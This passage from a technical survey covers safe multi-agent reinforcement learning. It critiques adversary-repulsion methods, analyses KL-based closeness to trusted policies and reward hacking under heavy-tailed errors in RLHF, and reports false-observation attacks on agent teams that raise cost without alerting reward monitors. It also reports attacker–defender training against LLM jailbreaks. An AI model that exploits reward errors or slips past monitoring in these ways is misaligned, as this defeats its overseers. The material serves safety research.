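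In SAAC, distance from the adversary can also fail to reflect cost because Flet-Berliac and Basu adjust β to reach a target divergence. In the table of hazards above, always choosing H2 meets a target of 4 just as well as always choosing S.

Averaging over states creates another loophole. In a harmless state, Q_adv is the same for all actions and the adversary chooses uniformly at random. With four actions, an agent that always picks the same one has a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, without being any safer. If nine-tenths of the sampled states are harmless, the agent can do this in all of them, copy the adversary exactly in the dangerous tenth, and still average 1.25. With a target of 1, the algorithm would then reduce β, whereas a multiplier tied to a cost budget would rise.

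### When repulsion outweighs the entropy bonus

In any one state, the agent's objective can be rearranged as

E[Q] + α · H(π) + β · D(π‖π_adv) = E[Q − β · ln π_adv] + (α − β) · H(π)

The first term on the right is linear in the agent's action probabilities, and entropy is strictly concave. The objective is therefore strictly concave only if β is below α, in which case it has a single maximum:

π(a|s) proportional to exp((Q(s, a) − β · ln π_adv(a|s)) / (α − β))

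If β equals α, the objective is linear and some deterministic policy is optimal. If β exceeds α, which SAAC allows because it tunes the two separately, the objective is convex and every deterministic policy is a local maximum, including the unsafe ones.

With continuous actions, repulsion can go wrong even when β is below α. Actor-critic methods often represent a policy by a Gaussian distribution. If the adversary's Gaussian has mean m and standard deviation σ, then

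−ln π_adv(a) = (a − m)² / (2σ²) + a constant

The distance reward grows with the square of the distance, so a Q-function with a fixed lower bound can't outweigh it at large distances. The entropy bonus affects how widely the agent's actions spread but doesn't stop their mean from drifting outwards.

Suppose a robot's steering command ranges from −1 to 1. A command of 0.1 steers it into a post, and any command below −0.8 steers it into a ditch. The adversary has learned to steer at the post, with m = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. Up to the constant, the repulsion bonus is 4.5β for the safe command −0.5 and 15.1β for −1, which leads into the ditch. A single Gaussian has one peak, so a Gaussian adversary can't mark both the post and the ditch as dangerous. Many implementations squash the Gaussian into the allowed range, but this doesn't change the divergence between two policies, so repulsion still pushes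 the agent to the edge of the range.

### The AdvEx-RL theorem

Rahman and colleagues support AdvEx-RL with a theorem stating that an agent can reduce the probability of unsafe trajectories by increasing its KL divergence from an optimal adversary. The state with one hazard and one safe action is a counterexample. An agent that copies the adversary takes the hazard with probability 0.73 and has a divergence of 0. If it instead always takes the hazard, its divergence rises to 0.31 and its cost rises to 1. The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions because the adversary is soft-optimal, knows the only hazard and leaves a safe action available.

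A weaker claim holds for a single decision, where the policy with the greatest possible divergence puts all its probability on the action with the lowest Q_adv. But gradient ascent may not find that policy. Maximising the divergence alone corresponds to α = 0 and β = 1, which is the convex case above, so an agent that starts by taking the hazard with probability 0.8 ends up always taking it.

An agent that maximises its total divergence from the adversary over many steps can still put itself in danger, because it can diverge more where the adversary strongly favours some actions over others. Suppose α₀ = 0.1 and the agent has four actions. In a room without hazards, the adversary acts at random, and the agent can add at most 1.39 to the total per step. At the edge of a drop, where one action costs 1 and the others cost nothing, the agent adds 10 per step by choosing a harmless action. The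 agent is therefore rewarded for staying at the edge, where a single slip causes a fall. The cost estimate that Rahman and colleagues add to their final objective counteracts this, but the theorem doesn't include it.

The proof begins by equating expected cost with a negative KL divergence. It takes the formula from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), where a student learns to imitate an expert. Write ρ_E and ρ_π for how often the expert and the student visit each pair of state and action. One of the algorithms in that paper gives the student the reward

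(ρ_E/ρ_π) · ln(ρ_π/ρ_E)

The average of this reward over the student's behaviour is −D(ρ_E‖ρ_π), so maximising it makes the student resemble the expert. Rahman and colleagues put the adversary in the expert's place and treat this reward as the environment's cost of violations. Nothing makes the two equal, since the imitation reward changes whenever the student's policy changes, while the cost of hitting a wall stays the same. *f-IRL* (2020) similarly objects that the function learned by AIRL, a related imitation method, can't be a fixed reward because it depends on the current policy.

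The step also reverses the divergence, from the D(π_adv‖π) that the imitation formula gives to D(π‖π_adv). In the example with two hazards, if the agent always chooses H1, D(π_adv‖π) is infinite but D(π‖π_adv) is 0.02.

Next, the proof uses an inequality that can be rearranged as

expected cost ≤ constant + D(π‖π_adv)

This upper limit on cost rises as the divergence grows. If the constant is 1, an agent at distance 0 has a cost of at most 1 and an agent at distance 2 has a cost of at most 3. Rahman and colleagues conclude that moving away from the adversary lowers the cost, but that doesn't follow from an upper limit that rises with distance.

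They also write that Pinsker's inequality bounds the KL divergence from above. It bounds it from below. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event, and Pinsker's inequality says that

total variation ≤ √(D/2)

Two policies can be close in total variation and still have a large KL divergence. If an agent copies the adversary 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action to which the adversary assigns a probability of 10^−100, the total variation is only 0.01 but the KL divergence is about 2.2. A Gaussian adversary assigns probabilities that small to actions about 21 standard deviations from its mean.

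Finally, the theorem assumes that from every state, some action reaches a neighbouring safe state with positive probability, though that probability may be tiny. With deterministic dynamics, this means that an agent can always stay safe, which rules out states where failure is unavoidable. In a team, the safe action may have to be a joint one. For example, if two robots must both brake to keep their load from going over a ledge, neither has a safe action while the other keeps pushing.

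### Two cars at a crossing

The form of the adversary also matters when several agents act. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing and collide if both go. They share a reward of 3 if both go, 2 if one goes and 0 if both wait. The designer can penalise each car by k for going or penalise the collision itself with weight λ.

| Cars that go | Reward | With a charge of k per car | With a penalty on the collision |
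|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 − 2k | 3 − λ |
| One | 2 | 2 − k | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charge produces the right behaviour only if k is between 1 and 2, since both cars go when k is below 1 and neither goes when it is above 2. The collision penalty works for any λ above 1.

Repelling each car from its own adversary is equivalent to the charge. With a collision cost of 1 and α₀ = 0.5, as for the two robots, k is 1.43β, so β must lie between 0.70 and 1.39. Repelling the cars from the joint policy penalises the collision by 2β relative to any other outcome, so any β above 0.5 is enough. These figures assume that the entropy bonus cancels the rest of the divergence, leaving only the charge or penalty.

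A k tuned for one crossing may not work at another. If a second crossing has twice the rewards, its charge must be between 2 and 4, which doesn't overlap with the first range. No single k works at both, whereas any λ above 2 does. The adversary can't adjust for the larger rewards, because its policy depends on costs and not on the agents' rewards.

Penalizing collisions still doesn't determine which car should go. If both cars use the same policy and see the same situation, each goes with the same probability x, and their expected reward after the penalty λ is 4x − (1 + λ)x². The best x is 2/(1 + λ). At λ = 3, both cars go in a quarter of runs, and λ must reach 19 to reduce collisions to 1%.

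### Staying close to a trusted policy

Pinsker's inequality is more useful in the opposite approach, where the agent's policy π stays close to a trusted policy. Suppose the cost lies between 0 and 1, the trusted policy's expected cost is 0.01, and the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.02. The total variation distance between them is then at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so the agent's expected cost in one step is at most 0.11. If the divergence is D(π‖π_trusted), an exact calculation lowers this limit to about 0.036.

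This bound requires no list of hazards and no particular form of the trusted policy, and it covers costs that depend on the joint action. Suppose the trusted policy at the crossing always sends car 1 and sends car 2 with probability 0.01. Each car can stay within a divergence of 0.02 from its own part of that policy without knowing the collision penalty. If both do, the joint divergence is at most 0.04, and the cars collide with a probability of at most 0.01 + √0.02 ≈ 0.15.

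Over several steps the divergences add up. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the fact that the KL divergence between two policies' trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If the divergence is at most κ in every state, then by step t, counting from 0, the total is at most (t + 1)κ. Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in that step's expected cost to √((t + 1)κ/2). Adding up the discounted increases gives

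V_c(s₀) ≤ trusted policy's V_c(s₀) + √(κ/2) / (1 − γ)^(3/2)

With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.02, the cost value can rise by at most 3.2, out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, the highest possible cost value, so it doesn't restrict the increase at all. To limit the increase to 1, κ would have to be 0.000002.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) presents an early method of this kind, designed to reduce side effects. A second, virtual agent learns only to avoid side effects, and the main agent's loss includes β times the distance between the two agents' policies. Miret and colleagues measured this distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and with an approximation of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They rejected KL divergence because it can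 be infinite and depends on the order of the policies.

The SARL experiments used SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine which cells live or die. The agent had to remove unwanted cells or build new patterns while disturbing little else. The comparison method subtracted a penalty for side effects from the reward. SARL generally matched this method on 100 test levels. In one task with cells that changed by themselves, the penalised agent caused few side effects because it did very little, while the SARL agents learned the task.

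A safe agent trained on one task also worked on others without retraining. But results depended strongly on β, and Miret and colleagues report runs they judged to have the best trade-offs. In both methods, agents with low side effects often accomplished little. The safe agent is itself a learned policy, so closeness to it guarantees at most the level of safety that policy has.

### A penalty on distance is weaker than a limit

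The bounds above assume that the divergence stays below a fixed number. Designers often subtract w times the divergence from the objective instead. The best policy in a given state is then

π(a|s) proportional to π_trusted(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/w)

as *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives in slightly different notation. An action that the trusted policy never takes keeps probability 0, whatever it earns. A rare action has no such protection. If the trusted policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 and a safe one otherwise, a value advantage of 6.9w makes the two equally likely.

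Updating the trusted reference policy during training weakens the penalty further. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with penalty weight w, resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each round, should reach the same optimum as a single round with weight w/k. Suppose the dangerous action is worth 1 more than the safe one and w = 1. The probability of the dangerous action is 0.003 after one round and 0.96 after ten. The KL limits in constrained policy updates also reset at each update.

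In the paper's experiments, resets led to a higher true reward than a single round, which the asymptotic argument doesn't explain. The experiments measure output quality, so they don't show that resets are harmless when safety comes from the reference policy. Keeping the reference fixed also has a drawback. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a poor reference limits performance, while putting less weight on staying close lets the agent exploit errors in the reward again.

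### Rare rewards of enormous size

Most work on the limits of closeness concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Designers usually penalise KL divergence from the original model so that errors in the learned reward do less damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with arbitrarily small divergence, but no more true utility than the original model.

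Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gets a reward above a million once in 10,000 runs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 100 or more, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.003. Nearly every run is unchanged, so the true utility hardly changes.

This doesn't contradict the bound of 0.11, which applies to costs between 0 and 1. But the same theorem also applies if the harm itself is heavy-tailed. An agent could then stay within any positive KL limit and still cause arbitrarily large expected harm by making extreme accidents slightly more frequent. A designer who relies on closeness therefore needs to know that the cost has an upper limit.

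Light-tailed errors are less of a problem because, as Kwa and colleagues prove, a small divergence then allows only a small change in average reward. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and true utility is light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without bound. They scored up to 30,000 token sequences with two open reward models, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, but a policy that produced the best one in 1% of runs would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. However, they doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice.

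Later papers propose several remedies:

- *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of extreme rewards. For any fixed limit on it, reward can't grow without bound if the tails are sub-Weibull. This class includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as the 1/t³ above.
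- *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward instead. The model's reward is the estimated probability that people would prefer its answer to a reference answer, which always lies between 0 and 1.
- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimates. With this model, policies trained without KL regularisation did better than policies trained with it, while the ordinary reward model still needed it.

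Bounding the reward also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

### When the trusted policy is only a model

In practice the trusted policy is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it with probability 0.01, and the agent copies the imitator. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then 0 and the people's is 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

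Total variation does obey the triangle inequality, so it gives a weaker bound for a single step. If both divergences involving the imitator are at most 0.02 and the people's expected cost is 0.01, the agent's cost is at most 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.21. This bound requires the imitator to be accurate in the current situation, which training supports only for situations that resemble the training data.

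Cohen and colleagues prove a result about how an idealised imitator handles new situations. The imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and favours those with short programs. For each hypothesis about normal behaviour, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event first happens, and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. No amount of training data from before the event changes their relative weight, because both predict it equally well. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. An agent that follows the second hypothesis diverges from the imitator by at most about 13.9 nats in total, however long it continues.

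More data helps only because simple events that have never happened before become rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, because even with a perfect imitator, an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions.

Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as both the imitator and the environment in their experiment. The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 per episode. They built this limit into the network because a fixed penalty either became irrelevant once the agent found a rewarding strategy or stopped it from learning at all.

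At a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which the imitator itself predicted silence. At a budget of 10, the agent did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the original model better than the agent in 89% of cases at a budget of 20 and 85% at a budget of 10.

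A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator. Silence was at least as frequent in longer chats with the same total budget. The researchers advise designers to watch the total divergence, since the average per token can look small even after the agent has switched to a different strategy.

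As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give a dangerous action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests a person's help. As long as the true model is in the set, the agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the idea because there is no practical way to compute such an imitator yet.

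## Attacks on trained teams and safeguards outside the value function

A cost value depends on the environment as well as the policy. A team that stays within its budget in a simulator may therefore exceed it on a slippery factory floor, even with the same policy. An attacker may also change the conditions, for example by tampering with a robot's sensors. Designers can prepare the agents for such changes during training or add a component that checks their actions during use.

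### Training against a disturbance

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, an agent trains alongside an adversary policy that learns to lower the agent's return by applying disturbances, such as pushes on a robot's body. These disturbances represent errors in the simulator. Extra friction, for instance, acts like an additional force at the points of contact.

This teaches the agent to protect its return, but not necessarily its safety. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the adversary attack the safety value, which is the smallest margin on a trajectory. This value now depends on both policies, because each next state s′ follows from the controller's action and the adversary's disturbance.

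Suppose the load near the ledge has stronger brakes, which cut its speed by 2 at each step until it stops. A gust can add 1 to the speed while the load is moving. The load starts 2 metres from the ledge at a speed of 3, and the controller always brakes.

| Adversary policy | Safety value |
|---|---|
| Never pushes | 1 |
| Pushes only at speed 3 | 0 |
| Always pushes | −1 |

The worst adversary makes the load fall, and no other controller could prevent this, so the starting state is outside the maximal robust invariant set. That set contains the states from which some controller can stay safe against every disturbance. It is the viability kernel under worst-case disturbances, so it is never larger than the ordinary kernel.

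A smaller set makes the robots slower. Two metres from the ledge, the load can stop from a speed of 4 if there are no gusts, but only from a speed of 2 if gusts are possible. The robots have to respect the lower limit even on calm days.

Li and colleagues find the set by alternating between two steps. They compute the controller's safety values under the worst disturbance, then switch the controller to the action with the highest worst-case value in each state. They prove that the values rise steadily to the optimum if there are finitely many states and actions. The guarantee covers only the disturbances that the designer specified.

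To make the safety value's recursion converge, they use a discounted version:

V_m(s) = (1 − γ_h) · m(s) + γ_h · min(m(s), V_m(s′))

The discount can make a dangerous state look safe. If the margin is 1 for ten steps and then stays at −0.1, a violation, the value at γ_h = 0.99 is still positive, at about 0.005. Li and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as γ_h approaches 1, then assume that γ_h is close enough. Li and Azizan's discount avoids the problem because it never turns a negative value positive.

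When the method uses neural networks, it learns the adversary too. In tests on classic control tasks, the method had no violations under the learned disturbances, while the comparison methods had many. Its performance without an adversary was comparable to theirs. However, a learned adversary may miss the worst disturbance. With an adversary that pushed only at speed 3, the load's starting state would have a value of 0, which counts as safe.

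### Protecting safety and return together

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRAC, which trains an agent against two adversaries, one that attacks safety and one that attacks the return. Inside the robust invariant set, the agent maximises its worst-case return using only actions that are safe against every disturbance. Outside the set, where the worst disturbance would eventually cause a violation, it tries to keep that violation small. Like Li and Azizan's later method for teams, DRAC learns a safety policy and a task policy.

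Li and colleagues state that both policies converge to the best possible ones in games with finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. But their formulas for the return are inconsistent. They calculate a policy's value against an adversary that sees the agent's action before responding, then improve the policy against one that doesn't.

Suppose the agent has three actions and there are two possible disturbances:

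| Agent's action | Reward under disturbance 1 | Reward under disturbance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the adversary can't see the action, the agent does best by tossing a fair coin between A and B, for an average of 0.5. If the adversary can see the action, the coin toss earns 0 and C is best. The improvement step picks the coin toss, although the stated objective gives it a value of 0. Using the same adversary in the improvement step and the objective would remove the mismatch. The safety result is unaffected, because an action counts as safe only if no disturbance can make it unsafe.

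The example also shows that optimizing for the worst case can lower the return an agent gets in practice. If disturbance 2 never occurs, an agent that always picks C gets 0.4 when it could have gotten 1. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that DRAC achieved high returns and lasting safety in their benchmarks with no adversary, with one that attacked safety and with one that attacked performance. DRAC outperformed all the comparison methods by a large margin.

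The theory treats the controlled system as a single player, so it applies to a team only under central control. An agent that chooses its own actions could treat its teammates as part of the disturbance, but this is often too cautious. At the crossing described earlier, neither car could ever go, because the other might go as well.

### False observations

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when an attacker gives some agents slightly false observations after training. The policies stay fixed, and the other agents still receive accurate observations. The study assumes a powerful attacker who knows the global state and can access the trained policies and critics.

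The tests covered MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag, which is HASAC with a multiplier for expected cost. The benchmarks were HalfCheetah from Safe MAMuJoCo, the ShadowHandReOrientation task from Safe MAIG and a simulated road junction without traffic lights. The table gives the results for the hand task with three of six agents compromised. The attack columns show the attack with the highest cost among those that did not lower the average reward, and the last column shows the cost under random noise of the same maximum size.

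| Algorithm | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, attack | Cost, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 | 128.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 586.4 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 46.9 |

An operator who monitored only the reward would have had no warning of the attack. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised the cost almost as much as the attack did, so these policies are fragile even without an attacker. But the noise also lowered the reward for all four algorithms, so it is easier to detect than the attack. The study counts any rise in cost as a successful attack, so the figures don't by themselves show that a team exceeded its budget.

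WCMASAC's cost more than tripled even though it limits the worst costs instead of the average. A CVaR limit covers the worst outcomes under the training conditions, and false observations change those conditions.

The two-robot game shows how reward and cost can rise together. Robots that have learned to take the corridor earn a reward of 2 with a cost of 0. If false observations send both up the ramp, they earn 4 with a cost of 1. If false observations mislead only one robot, the reward and cost are both 0, so the cost rises only when both are misled.

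The study argues that safety rules create a weakness, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. All four algorithms have safety terms, so the comparison can't show whether teams without such terms would be less vulnerable. The study also proves that when a team is exactly at its safety limit, the unaffected agents generally have some response that cancels a small rise in cost, but a fixed policy won't necessarily produce that response.

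### How harm grows with the number of compromised agents

The study also limits how much the expected cost can rise when an attack alters the observations of m agents for one step:

rise in cost ≤ 2 · m² · ε · L · B

Here ε is the largest change to an observation, and L limits how strongly an agent's action probabilities respond to such a change. B is the most that one agent's action can change the expected discounted cost. Tripling ε triples the bound, but tripling m multiplies it by nine. The study therefore suggests that compromising more agents could do more harm than altering observations more strongly.

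The square comes from the method of proof. If we switch the agents to their altered policies one at a time, each switch changes that agent's action probabilities by at most εL in total variation, so it raises the expected cost by at most εLB. The total rise is therefore at most m · ε · L · B under the same assumptions. With three compromised agents, this limit is one-sixth of the published one.

For a whole episode, the study's bound adds a term that grows with m³. This term is also unnecessary, because the exact formula for a change in cost value gives a bound of m · ε · L · B/(1 − γ), with B taken at its largest value over all states.

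The measured growth is closer to linear. On the hand task, the rise in cost was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large with three compromised agents as with one, depending on the algorithm. Larger changes to the observations did not always do more harm.

The study suggests defending against attacks by comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed cost while the team is in use. It also suggests training policies to react less to small changes in their observations, which would reduce L in both bounds.

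### An attacker and a defender for language models

Adversarial training can also make language models safer. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Meta, December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues train an attacker model and a defender model together. The attacker rephrases a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers the new version.

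A third model, the judge, compares pairs of answers. It rewards the defender for helping with harmless requests and for deflecting harmful ones, which means giving a safe answer on a related subject. The attacker is rewarded when the defender does the reverse, which trains it to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection.

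Each model is penalized for KL divergence from its own reference model. This is the trusted-policy term from the previous section, not a repulsion term, because nothing rewards the defender for differing from the attacker. The penalty's main purpose is to keep the text readable, which also makes training easier.

Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique equilibrium because the defender's best answer doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. Their formula for that answer uses the original request and its category, but the defender sees only the attacker's rephrased version. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each.

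They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model under test. PAIR uses readable text, and GCG uses unreadable strings.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, fixed HarmBench prompts | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
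| Successful attacks, PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| Successful attacks, GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard score for general usefulness | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

The gains were smaller against GCG, which uses unreadable strings that were deliberately excluded from training. Llama also refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones much more often on one test, although it complied slightly more often on another test of the same kind.

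In further tests on Qwen, the full method cut the attack success rate on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts from 69.6% to 8.5%. The rate fell only to 16.6% when the attacker did not learn to attack. Other changes to training raised the rate more, to 30.8% when the judge scored answers singly instead of in pairs, and to 49.5% when only the newest version of each model generated text for training, instead of a running average of its versions.

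### Shields built from contracts

Training against an adversary still leaves safety to a learned policy. With a shield, the value function needs no information about the danger. But if a shield has always kept two robots off the ramp, they have never experienced the cost, so they may take the ramp once somebody removes the shield.

In a team, the designer has to divide one rule among agents that act separately. At the crossing, the only unsafe joint action is for both cars to go, and a central shield could block exactly that. If each car instead has its own shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, both cars have to wait and they earn 0, although sending one car would earn 2.

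Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with contracts. A contract gives each agent an obligation and lets the others rely on it. If car 2's obligation is always to wait, car 1 may choose freely. The method works as follows:

1. The designer writes the global rule in a fragment of linear temporal logic that can express what must never happen.
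2. The algorithm searches for contracts whose obligations together imply the global rule.
3. It turns each obligation into a small automaton that detects when a violation has become unavoidable.
4. It combines the automata with a model of the environment and gives each agent a list of permitted actions in each state. Every combination of permitted actions must keep all the obligations.
5. During training, a selection algorithm chooses among the approved contracts according to the team's reward.

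Adalat and colleagues prove that every run these lists permit satisfies the global rule, during both training and use. They also prove that the best safe deterministic policy remains available if the set of contracts can represent it. They evaluated the method's reward and safety in six cooperative environments, but the guarantee depends on the model in step 4, which must be finite and include every state that could follow a joint action. The model doesn't need the exact probabilities.

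The agents must also follow the same contract. If two cars each rely on the other to wait, both might go.

Earlier shields for separate agents were more restrictive. Adalat and colleagues describe a method by Brorholt and colleagues that puts the agents in a fixed order, and each agent may rely only on guarantees from those before it. Contracts don't need this order because step 4 checks all the obligations together. However, the number of possible contracts grows quickly. Ten candidate obligations for each of five agents give 100,000 combinations, so the algorithm limits its search. If it misses the contract that allows the best joint behaviour, the team loses reward.

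A contract also can't force progress. Requiring car 2 to wait until car 1 has crossed is more useful than requiring it to wait forever. But if car 1 never moves, both cars can stand still indefinitely without breaking the rule, because only the reward encourages car 1 to go.

### Controlling movement near a limit

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with continuous movement, where a shield can't list the permitted actions. Every few steps, a learned policy gives each robot a nearby target position. A fixed controller then steers the robot towards the target and alters any command that would break a safety constraint.

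The controller adds a slack variable y ≥ 0 to the constraint h ≤ 0, so that h + y = 0. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and every point on it is safe. The controller cancels any drift away from the surface, corrects small numerical errors and permits only movement along the surface.

Suppose a robot sets its own speed and must not hit a wall. The slack y is its distance from the wall in metres. In a simple version of the method, a commanded speed u becomes

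u · y / √(1 + y²)

The robot moves at 71% of the commanded speed when it is 1 metre from the wall and at 10% when it is 10 centimetres away, so it never reaches the wall. In this version, it also moves away from the wall at reduced speed, so working near obstacles takes longer.

To avoid collisions, each robot keeps a safety distance that includes the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration. For two robots, a is the sum of their available decelerations. If each can brake at 1 m/s² and their closing speed is 2 m/s, the braking distance is 1 metre. If only one brakes, it is 2 metres. The guarantee therefore depends on every robot running a working controller.

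Guo and colleagues claim that their method ensures safety at every time step, in training as well as in use, under what they call mild assumptions. The designer must know the equations of motion, and the control input must enter them linearly. Safety rates in simulation fell just short of perfect, which suggests that the assumptions don't always hold exactly. Policies trained with three robots and three obstacles still had high success rates and almost no loss of safety with up to 21 robots or obstacles. The method performed best overall among the safe multi-agent methods they compared.

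The constraints don't determine which robot goes first, so two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can satisfy them by stopping forever. Guo and colleagues note that purely control-based methods often lead to such deadlocks when there are several obstacles. In their method, the learned targets are meant to guide the robots around each other, but the safety guarantee doesn't ensure that the robots get past.

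### What each method requires

The safeguards outside the value function give stronger guarantees than learned encodings, but they need more knowledge in advance.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier | Simulator, cost and budget | At best, average cost under training conditions | Violations during training |
| Training against disturbances | Simulator and the set of possible disturbances | Safety in every state of the robust invariant set, with exact values | Extra caution in calm conditions |
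| Contract shield | Finite model of possible transitions | Safety in every permitted run | Lost reward if a contract is missing, possible standstill |
| Constraint manifold | Equations of motion and braking limits | Safety at every time step, if the model holds | Slow movement near obstacles, possible deadlock |

A shield can also work without a model. AdvEx-RL's shield, for example, uses a learned critic instead, so it is only as reliable as that critic.

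False observations can defeat all four methods. If a sensor overstates the distance between two approaching robots by half a metre, the constraint-manifold controller starts braking half a metre too late. A designer who knows the largest possible error can add it to the safety distance. Similarly, a contract shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor reading. Both corrections make the team more cautious, and they fail if an attacker can cause a larger error than the designer assumed.
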